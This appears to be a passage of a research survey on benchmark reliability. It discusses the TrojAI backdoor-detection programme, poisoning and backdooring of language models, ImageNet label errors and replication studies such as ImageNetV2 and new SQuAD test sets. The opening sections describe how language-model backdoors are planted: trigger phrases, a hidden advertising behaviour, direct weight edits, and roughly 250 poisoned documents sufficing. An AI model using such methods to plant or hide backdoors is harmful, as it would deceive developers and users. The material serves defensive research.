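### Can people spot the trigger?

Poisoned text also has to get past human readers. Sheng and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned news items from the AG News dataset with 160 ordinary ones and asked people which were machine-generated. People were right 90.3% of the time when the trigger was a rare word and 78.3% when it was punctuation in carefully chosen places.

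The 78.3% accuracy is slightly below the 80% that someone would get by calling every item human-written. But people must have noticed some of the altered texts, because the study's other measure, the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of item, was 61.9% for the punctuation attack, compared with 44.4% for someone who always answers "human".

### TrojAI: finding the poisoned models

In all these experiments the testers know the trigger, but a company that downloads a model doesn't, and may not even know whether there is one. The US government's TrojAI programme tested whether software could detect if a model had a backdoor, also called a Trojan. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the main tests.

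*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes 19,264 trained models, roughly half of them poisoned. They included image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. A backdoor detector received a model and had to estimate the probability that the model contained a backdoor. Each model counted as one test item, so a round with 360 test models produced 360 results per detector, however many questions each model could answer.

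For each round, NIST usually made three sets of models. It published the training set so that research teams could build their detectors. It kept the test set on its own servers because the aim was automatic detection, and people with access to the models might have found backdoors by inspecting them. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, and the detectors ran without internet access or human help. NIST used the third set, the holdout, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

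The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability, the penalty is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

A detector that always outputs 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 2.3, which rises to 6.9 if the probability is 0.999, although both verdicts are equally wrong. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, which did not make them better at telling clean models from backdoored ones.

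NIST later made ROC-AUC the main metric. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The poisoned model has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every poisoned model above every clean one gives 1.

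### The question-answering rounds

TrojAI ran two rounds on extractive question answering, the type of task in SQuAD. The September 2021 round had 120 training models, 360 test models and 360 holdout models. The August 2023 round had 120 training models, 240 test models and no holdout set.

The 2023 round added another definition of a working backdoor. NIST accepted a poisoned model only if its F1 score was above 0.75 on both clean and triggered data, with answers on the triggered data scored against the attacker's answer. This is looser than requiring an exact match with a fixed answer, because F1 gives partial credit.

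A rule of this kind leaves out weak backdoors, which might be harder to find. Reese and colleagues report a test on models that NIST had trained for the 2023 round but rejected because their triggers worked too poorly. Most had a triggered F1 between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. The testers ran every detector submitted by March 2024 on these models. ROC-AUC fell by a median of less than 0.05, so detectors that could find strong backdoors could generally find weak ones too.

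The same check gave a different result for larger language models. In a 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams each had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the test set. On models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. Each of these two sets had only 12 models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a perfect score on a small set of strong backdoors is little evidence that a detector can find weaker ones.

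### What TrojAI found out about its own tests

The way NIST planted a backdoor sometimes made it easy to find. In the 2024 round, some models had learned a fixed trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase was repeated so often during poisoning that these models would complete it when given only the word "mercury". A detector could look for such completions without solving the general problem of finding backdoors.

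Another test used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input. When the attacker's text always came immediately after the trigger in training, the probes' best ROC-AUC averaged 0.998. When it came at a random later point, the average fell to 0.865. The text's position affected detection more than the backdoor's success rate did.

In three early image rounds, many detectors did well on models from their own round but badly on models from the other two, although some teams' later detectors did better across rounds. Detectors often scored better on the published training models than on the withheld ones, a sign of overfitting. But test and holdout scores were similar, so repeated submissions had not revealed much about the test set. These results are good evidence for keeping test models secret, at least when NIST limits how often teams can submit.

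Reese and colleagues say that many detectors worked well across different network designs and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to other details, such as the learning rate, the number of training passes and the kind of trigger. A collection that varied only the dataset would therefore miss much of what makes detectors fail. Moving from images to language was harder still, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods.

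Some clean models had also learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that resembled backdoors. NIST's labels record whether someone planted a trigger, so flagging a model for one of these shortcuts counts as a false positive even though the weakness is real.

Two approaches to detecting backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast, but it worked less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate the backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

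According to the report's summary, large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, which seems at odds with the perfect scores in 2024. Much of the difference is probably because that round used fixed phrases as triggers, while an attacker can instead use a topic or the course of a conversation.

### Can a defender remove the backdoor?

TrojAI also tested repairs, with a score called fidelity:

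fidelity = (reduction in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

For large language models, accuracy meant the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. On a leaderboard for repairing such models, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left triggers working about 66% of the time. Another entry cut this to about 41%, but its repaired models got 25% of the MMLU questions right, no better than guessing among four options.

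Like BackdoorBench's combined score, fidelity can make a repair that ruins the model look better than it is. The least damaged models on the leaderboard scored about 59%. If that was also the score before repair, a method that stopped every trigger but left the models guessing at random would have a fidelity of 0.25 / 0.59, or 0.42, which is not far behind the best entry. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

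### From answer spans to free text

General-purpose language models have largely taken over tasks such as extractive question answering and sentiment classification, and backdoor research has shifted to these models too. TrojAI's later rounds used a modified version of OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written responses. In one case, the poisoned model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It wrote new advertisements to suit new questions, so a tester could not score it by looking for one fixed string.

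BackdoorLLM (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in text-generating models, uses instructions from Stanford's Alpaca dataset and harmful requests from AdvBench, among other datasets. An attacker may try to make the model refuse a harmless instruction or comply with a harmful one. SQuAD provides a short reference answer for every question, but these answers are of little help in judging whether either kind of attack has succeeded.

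The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned, does not always apply to backdoor attacks on language models. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which changes a model's weights directly, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. It often had a success rate near 100%. A fair description of such an attack has to say how many examples the attacker needed and what access they had.

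### Should researchers report a percentage or a number?

When attackers do poison the training data, the percentage of poisoned data can be misleading. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger models more text, as developers normally do. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

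About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the required share of poisoned data had stayed constant, the attacker would have needed over 5,000 documents for the largest models. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning.

The SQuAD studies cannot show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their percentage of the training set. Each study used a training set of one fixed size, so doubling the number also doubled the percentage. In a dataset 20 times as large, the 27 questions that Li and colleagues altered might still be enough, or the attacker might need 540.

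The percentage of poisoned examples still helps someone inspecting the data estimate the chance of finding one. If 27 of 92,024 examples are poisoned, a person who checks 1,000 at random has about a 25% chance of seeing at least one. With the same 27 in a dataset 20 times as large, the chance is about 1.5%. Researchers need to report both the number of poisoned examples, which is a better guide to the attacker's effort, and the percentage, which is a better guide to the chance of discovery. They also need to report the size of the training set and whether they are counting paragraphs, questions or documents.

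The number of poisoned examples needed may not stay nearly constant for every backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model in the experiment was small by current standards. A subtler behaviour might need more examples, and later safety training might remove it. Even so, an attack that needs 1% of a small dataset does not necessarily need 1% of a large one, so developers cannot assume that adding clean data will dilute the poison.

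## Which faults in the datasets distort attack and defence results?

Errors in a dataset's official answers make attack and defence scores less reliable. On ImageNet, about one official label in eight is wrong, and almost a third of the images have other correct labels that standard scoring ignores. These faults probably make attacks on ImageNet look more successful than they are, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have far fewer wrong labels. The problem with SQuAD is that a model can find many of the answers without understanding the whole question or paragraph.

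### How many ImageNet labels are wrong?

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which attack researchers normally use, and called the result ReImageNet. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the original workers only confirmed or rejected the class whose search query had found each image, and weren't asked what else it showed.

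For ReImageNet, seven trained annotators each worked on groups of related classes. They looked through the pictures in a class and wrote a definition to fit them. They then drew a box around every object they noticed at first sight that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes. Software suggested boxes and classes, which the annotators could ignore. A second round of checks, with suggestions from language models that also accept images, is still under way.

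| What the annotators found in the image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The labels are wrong for 12% of the images (the last three rows). For example, an image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Several labels are valid for 33.3% of the images (the second and fourth rows). Only 57% of the images have exactly one valid label that matches the official one.

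Some classes also overlap, although the challenge's organisers tried to prevent this. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" mean the same thing, and every bathtub is a tub.

The 12% figure is an estimate. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and the software's suggestions may have influenced them. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared ReImageNet with ReaL, an earlier relabelling, and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Guo counted 11.1% of the original labels as wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL. Estimates of how many images have several labels vary even more, from 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier audits. Volkov and colleagues think their figure is higher because they first asked annotators to label everything they could find.

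### Earlier audits

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) created the ReaL labels for *Are we done with ImageNet?* by having a varied set of models propose classes for each image and asking people which were correct. The best recent models matched people's answers better than the original labels did. Models that scored higher on the original labels still tended to score higher on the new ones, but the link was weaker for recent models. Beyer and colleagues concluded that some of the apparent progress on ImageNet came from learning the quirks of its labelling process.

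Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten datasets. They used trained models to flag examples whose labels looked wrong, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

| Dataset | Examples checked by software | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
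|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet-1k, validation set | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 725 | 2.90% |

The true rates of mislabelling may be higher because the workers checked only the examples that the software had flagged. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. However, Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if six percentage points more of ImageNet's images were mislabelled, ResNet-18 would beat the larger network ResNet-50 when both were scored on corrected labels.

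Wrong labels matter little for security results on CIFAR-10, where even the best defence fails on about 26% of attacked images. A bigger problem is that the attack sometimes changes what the image shows, as Bartoldson and colleagues found.

### Why do corrected labels help some models more than others?

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the old and new labels, counting any valid label as correct and leaving out images with no ImageNet class. Accuracy was higher on the new labels by 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points for three multimodal language models, including GPT-5.4, but by only 0.05 to 1.2 points for four models that rely on ImageNet's training labels.

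One possible reason is that the language models made more mistakes to begin with, so the new labels could correct more of their answers. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the new labels turned about 19% of GPT-5.4's errors into correct answers, after allowing for answers that became wrong, compared with 9% for EfficientNetV2 and less than 1% for EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten.

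A better explanation is that models trained on ImageNet have learned patterns in how its images were labelled. The training and validation labels came from much the same process, so a model can learn which of several objects in a picture usually determines the label. It can also learn that "tiger cat" pictures include tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. A multimodal language model is less likely to have learned these patterns.

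An earlier, partial relabelling, which covered 625 classes, supports this. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,972 images that showed an ImageNet class but not the one in the original label. The published scores imply that EVA-02 gave the original, wrong label for about 61% of these images and a correct one for 28%, while GPT-4o gave each for about 38%.

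Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors by the new annotators. The annotators also saw suggestions from models trained on images and text, which could have made the new labels slightly more favourable to similar models.

For multimodal models, the way researchers match free-text answers to the 1,000 classes can matter more than wrong labels. Kisel and colleagues measured LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy at 43.4% when it had to repeat a class name exactly from a list, and at 62.0% when it could answer freely and software chose the class name closest in meaning. With exact matching, an attack that only changed the model's wording would count as a success.

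### When an attack produces a true answer

One ReImageNet picture has the original label "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and several other ImageNet classes. If an attack changes a model's answer from "mouse" to "keyboard", it counts as a success because the new answer differs from the original label, even though the new answer is also correct.

To see which way this biases the scores, let yᵢ be the official label of image i and Lᵢ the set of all its true labels. Standard robust accuracy and a version that accepts any true label are

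R = (1/N) Σᵢ min over δ in S of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

R* = (1/N) Σᵢ min over δ in S of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) ∈ Lᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the official label is one of the true ones, any answer that counts as correct in R also counts in R*. On those images, standard scoring can therefore understate a model's robustness but never overstate it. This follows from the definitions, but they don't tell us how large the bias is.

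The defended ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy, so attacks turned predictions from right to wrong on about 26% of all images. In the whole validation set, 30.6% of images have several correct labels including the official one. If the same share applies to the images lost to attacks, up to roughly 8 percentage points of the loss could be changes from one correct label to another. Counting those as correct would raise average robust accuracy to at most about 55%.

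The real correction is probably much smaller, because many attacks must end in a class that isn't in the picture. An attacker who knew all the true labels could also search for a class outside that set. But pictures with several objects may be easier to attack, and would then make up more than 30.6% of the successes.

The bias should be smallest for ordinary networks under white-box attack. An attacker can make such a network predict almost any class, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they got one to label images as ostriches, so its robust accuracy would be near zero under either scoring rule. The bias could be larger for defended models and transferred attacks, because the attacker has less control over the model's output.

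Wrong labels can bias the scores in either direction. The official label for the suspension bridge is "pier". If a model also answers "pier" and an attack changes the answer to "suspension bridge", the attack counts as a success even though it corrected a mistake. If a defended model keeps answering "pier" under attack, the defence counts as a success even though the answer is wrong.

| Score on ImageNet | Probable effect of the label faults | Basis |
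|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Too low, especially for multimodal language models | Measured |
| Robust accuracy, official label true | Too low or unaffected | Follows from the definition; size not measured |
| Robust accuracy, official label wrong | Too high or too low | Inference |
| Fooling ratio | Overstates harm, because any change of answer counts | Inference |
| Success of attacks aimed at a random wrong class | Almost none, because the class is rarely in the picture | Inference |
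| Backdoor attack success | Almost none | Inference |

The last row is based on a similar calculation. ReImageNet's label counts imply that an average class appears in only about 0.1% of the images officially labelled as other classes. Objects of the attacker's target class that really are in those images would therefore rarely lead a clean model to predict that class.

Label errors could also make poisoned images harder to find. A dirty-label attack at a 1% poisoning rate changes about 12,800 training labels. If the training set had the same 12% error rate as the validation set, it would already contain about 154,000 wrong labels, or 12 for every poisoned image. ReImageNet doesn't cover the training set, so this estimate is only a guess.

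### What researchers have measured

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 validation images that seven networks all classified correctly, altered them to attack each network, and tested the altered images on the other networks. In 289,244 cases, the altered image also fooled the network it was tested on. They report that in 71% of these cases, the network's new answer was among its top five predictions for the unaltered image, but their raw counts give 75%.

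This does not mean that 71% of the new answers were correct. When the original picture showed a dog or a related animal, 85% of the successful attacks made the network name another animal in that group. A model that mistakes a terrier for another breed is still wrong, though less seriously than if it had answered "ship". The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, almost ten times the usual ImageNet budget, so the proportions may differ in a standard test.

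*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) proposes scoring attacks partly by how far the wrong label is in meaning from the right one. This would treat mistaking one terrier breed for another as less severe than mistaking a terrier for a ship. It wouldn't solve the problem of images that show several objects but have only one label. If a picture shows a mouse on a desk, an attack that changes the answer from "mouse" to "desk" could still count as severe, even though both answers are correct.

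Studies that didn't involve attacks suggest that the choice of labels can greatly affect measured accuracy. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 60% of model errors to missing labels for other objects in the picture. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), cropping training images more aggressively lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes by 5% with the original labels but by only 1% with the ReaL labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found that accepting several labels per image also shrank the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, a newer test set.

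Researchers could measure the effect on attacks fairly simply by rescoring existing attacked images with ReImageNet's labels, then running new attacks that have to avoid every true label. Until someone does, differences between similar ImageNet defences are probably more reliable than their absolute scores, because most of these models learned from the same labels. Comparisons between such a defence and a multimodal language model are less reliable.

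### Test sets made from models' failures

When models get too good at a benchmark, researchers sometimes build a harder one from images that models still get wrong. This method can collect label errors, because a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right but the label is not.

Guo used ReImageNet to identify wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set. All 66 classifiers in one group, trained with ImageNet labels, misclassified the same 1,892 images. Among those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark would want.

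Guo explains the effect with the formula

θ = πc / f.

In the original set, 11.1% of labels were wrong. The filter passed 3.8% of all images, and 61% of those had wrong labels. It therefore passed about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. Stricter filters tended to leave a higher share of wrong labels.

ImageNet-Hard is a test set of images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of these ImageNet images have no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. The dataset's creators had already removed 2,280 doubtful images and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty.

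The effect on accuracy depends on the method used to correct the answers. Adding ReImageNet's labels to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half from 62.5% to 70.5%. Replacing the old answers with those labels, and leaving out images with no ImageNet class, raised it only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model lost credit for naming objects that weren't there. The ten best models moved by at most two places in the ranking.

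ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and researchers use it to test robustness without an attacker. Guo found no clear concentration of label errors in it. One annotator judged 200 of its images without seeing the models' answers and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to decide (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), which is close to ImageNet's 11.1%. One reason may be that ImageNet-A's makers had people select clear pictures of single objects from the photographs the ResNet-50 had misclassified.

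Volkov and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They found that when GPT-5.4 and another strong model agreed on an image, their answer contradicted the label 5.8 times as often on ImageNet-A as on the same classes in ImageNet. They took this as a sign that ImageNet-A had multiplied ImageNet's label errors. But ImageNet-A's makers chose pictures that fool models, so two models may well make the same mistake on them. Guo's direct check is more convincing on this point, although it relies on one person and a small sample.

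The same filtering could affect attack research. As defences improve, the images on which every defence still fails may increasingly be ones with wrong or incomplete labels, so the last few percentage points of robust accuracy could be the least meaningful. Nobody has yet tested this on attacked ImageNet images.

### Can a model answer SQuAD questions without understanding them?

Suppose a paragraph contains one date, in the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", and the question is "When did the bridge open?" A model can answer by reading only the word "when" and finding a date, or by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Neither method requires it to understand what happened to the bridge.

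For *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton trained models on several reading datasets with useful information from only the question or only the passage. In some datasets, the models could still answer many of the questions. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, models that had only the passage were more than 50% accurate. SQuAD was much harder to answer this way, and Kaushik and Lipton considered it unusually well designed.

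In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Saku Sugawara and colleagues applied a subtler test to 12 datasets, including SQuAD. They classed a question as easy if a model could answer it from its first few words, or if the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Two standard models did considerably worse on the remaining questions. The two studies are compatible, because a model may need something from both the question and the passage without needing all of either.

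The word matching that made models vulnerable to AddSent's misleading sentences may therefore come partly from SQuAD. If the sentence that shares the most words with the question usually contains the answer, a model can do well in training by choosing that sentence without checking the details.

The attack therefore reveals a real weakness in models trained on SQuAD, and their high scores on unaltered paragraphs overstate how well they read. But the size of the drop doesn't show how badly the same kind of network would do after training on questions where this shortcut fails. To separate the effect of the training data from that of the network, researchers would need to train one copy of the network on each kind of question and run the same attack on both.

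### Where the images came from

CIFAR-10's pictures come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University published in 2008. They typed nouns from WordNet into search engines and saved the results at 32 by 32 pixels. In 2020, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu reported that the collection's labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. It also contained offensive pictures. Its creators withdrew it and asked other researchers to delete their copies.

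CIFAR-10 is still available, although the larger collection its pictures came from, 80 Million Tiny Images, was withdrawn after researchers found offensive labels in it. Those labels do not affect CIFAR-10 scores, because its makers considered them unreliable and labelled their pictures separately. The withdrawal matters more for defences trained on extra pictures from the collection. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) added 500,000 of these to CIFAR-10's training set, with labels from a classifier, and others reused them. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 has a robust accuracy of about 66% when trained with the extra pictures and 57.14% without them.

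Researchers who respect the withdrawal cannot repeat that training. They also cannot search the full collection for near-copies of CIFAR-10's test images. Carmon and colleagues removed the near-copies they found, but any that remain could inflate a defence's score. Later defences mostly avoid the problem by training on artificial images.

ImageNet had similar problems with its categories of people. Its team reviewed 2,832 of them, judged more than half offensive or sensitive, and removed those from the full collection. This has little direct effect on attack results, because ImageNet-1k has only three classes of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The team later blurred faces in ImageNet-1k, which lowered the accuracy of ordinary classifiers by about one percentage point or less. Two papers that report results on ImageNet-1k may therefore have started from slightly different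 images.

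## Do results on much-used datasets carry over to new data?

Even if every label were correct, a benchmark result might not hold on new data. Ordinary image classifiers and reading models that score higher on ImageNet or SQuAD have generally scored higher on new data too, although their scores are often lower there. There is much less evidence on whether results for attacks and defences carry over.

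Papers often run three separate risks together:

- Adaptive overfitting happens when researchers keep choosing methods by their results on one test set. Some of those methods suit the particular examples by luck, so their scores are too high.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. A model's score on web photographs can be perfectly honest and still say little about pictures from a car's camera.
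- Narrow selection happens when a whole field chooses its methods on the same few datasets. The winning methods may be worse elsewhere than ones that researchers dropped.

A new test set of the same kind as the old one can reveal adaptive overfitting. Detecting distribution shift requires a different kind of data, and detecting narrow selection requires comparing many methods on many datasets.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

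Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site also used for ImageNet, and limited them to pictures uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 48 candidates for a class at once and selected the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

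The workers also judged some of the original validation images, without knowing which they were. For each class, the researchers picked ten new images with a similar spread of selection frequencies to the original images. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. The researchers also removed wrong images by hand. The final dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images in 1,000 classes.

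Every model did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed.

| Model | Original accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

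The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the best models five years earlier.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the much larger populations of images from which the two sets come. With A for accuracy,

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

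The first bracket is the effect of adaptive overfitting, the second of distribution shift, and the third of chance. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for at most about one percentage point.

The other two parts are impossible to separate for a single model, but a long series of models gives a clue. Later models came after more years of tuning on the same images, so if adaptive overfitting were serious, they should lose more on new ones. In fact they lost slightly less. The results lie close to the line

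new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

A model that scores 70% on the original images would be expected to score 57.5% on the new ones, a loss of 12.5 points. A model that scores 80% would be expected to score 68.6%, a loss of 11.4 points.

Recht and colleagues did the same for CIFAR-10, with 2,000 new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that its creators later withdrew. Researchers have probably tuned models more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because experiments on it take little compute. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. The slope of the line was 1.69, so the better models again lost less. A common type of wide residual network fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, and the best model from 98.4% to 95.5%.

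These results are evidence against the kind of overfitting in which test-set scores keep rising while accuracy on new data stays the same. They don't rule out a milder kind that inflates every model's score by about the same amount.

So much reuse did surprisingly little harm. Recht and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. Researchers may notice a new method only when it clearly beats the old ones, which limits how much they learn about the test set from each attempt. Or the models may be so similar that few could do well on the test set by luck. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks did make many of the same mistakes.

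### How much of the drop comes from the choice of images?

Recht and colleagues blamed small differences in how people had selected the images, and made two easier versions of ImageNetV2 to test this. All three versions came from the same pool of Flickr pictures.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
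| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of images therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the range across the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. But that choice did not seem to explain the main result. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched images should have been slightly easier, if anything.

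Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. They explain it with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and looks for fair coins that match the rigged ones. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times and appear to match, but it will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

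Selection frequencies from ten workers are just as noisy. Most of the Flickr candidates were poor examples of their class, so a candidate with a high measured frequency had often scored high by chance. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a similar check years before, so their high frequencies were more likely to be accurate.

In a simplified model of the process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the images in the finished dataset has the intended quality, and the rest are no better than the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the pool of candidates. If α and β are both 2, 71% of the images have the intended quality with ten workers per image, and 91% with 40.

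Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder after all. Adjusting for this difference shrank the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty workers per image still leave some noise, and two ways of correcting for it reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The researchers prefer the last estimate, which has a margin of 1.5 points either way.

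The figure depends on the statistical model, but all three estimates are less than half the original drop. Accepting several correct labels per image, as described in the previous section, also shrinks the drop.

The correction makes the evidence against adaptive overfitting a little weaker. Engstrom and colleagues measured a slope of 1.13 before the correction and 1.01 after it, with a margin of 0.09. Better models therefore no longer have a clear advantage on the new images, and the slope could be slightly below 1, as mild overfitting would produce. However, the correction also leaves a smaller drop to explain. Some or all of the remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting or from further differences between the two sets of images.

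### New questions for SQuAD

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD 1.1 in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. One used 48 new articles from the same list of prominent Wikipedia pages that SQuAD used, in versions from about the time of SQuAD's release. The others used *New York Times* articles, posts from the discussion site Reddit, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowd workers wrote and answered the questions using SQuAD's original instructions and web pages, so the main difference between the sets was the source of the text.

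The researchers ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 from SQuAD's training set.

| Source of the new test set | Questions | Average change in F1, models | Change in F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | −3.8 | −0.1 |
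| Reddit | 9,803 | −14.0 | −2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | −17.4 | −3.0 |

Only the Wikipedia row tests adaptive overfitting, and the drop there is small. Its slope of 0.92 means that better models tended to lose more. XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7 points, while an old BiDAF model lost 0.7. Slightly noisier reference answers are a better explanation for this pattern than mild overfitting, which would also affect the best models most. Noisier answers would mainly lower the scores of those who get nearly everything else right, and the researchers' own scores also fell by 2.7 points, although they had not tuned anything on the test set. On a subset that the researchers checked by hand, the models' scores rose by 0.86 points on average.

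The SQuAD result also helps attack research directly, because attackers use SQuAD's public development questions. Model builders had tuned on these questions for years, yet scores on them closely matched scores on the secret test set. The exceptions were three models whose makers had trained them on the development questions.

Together with ImageNetV2, this is good evidence that years of competition did not make the rankings meaningless. Miller and colleagues note that a replication of MNIST and a study of contests on Kaggle, a competition website, also found little or no adaptive overfitting. These studies don't address the separate problem that newer language models may have been trained on the answers to public test sets.

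Distribution shift had a large effect on the Reddit and Amazon results. People lost only about 3 points, so most of the models' losses cannot be due to unclear questions. Better models lost less. On Amazon reviews, the old BiDAF model fell from 77.2% to 56.2%, while a large BERT model fell from 92.7% to 80.8%.

A model's high rank on SQuAD did not always carry over to new data. XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 points of exact match on the *New York Times* questions, far more than similar models, including other versions of XLNet.

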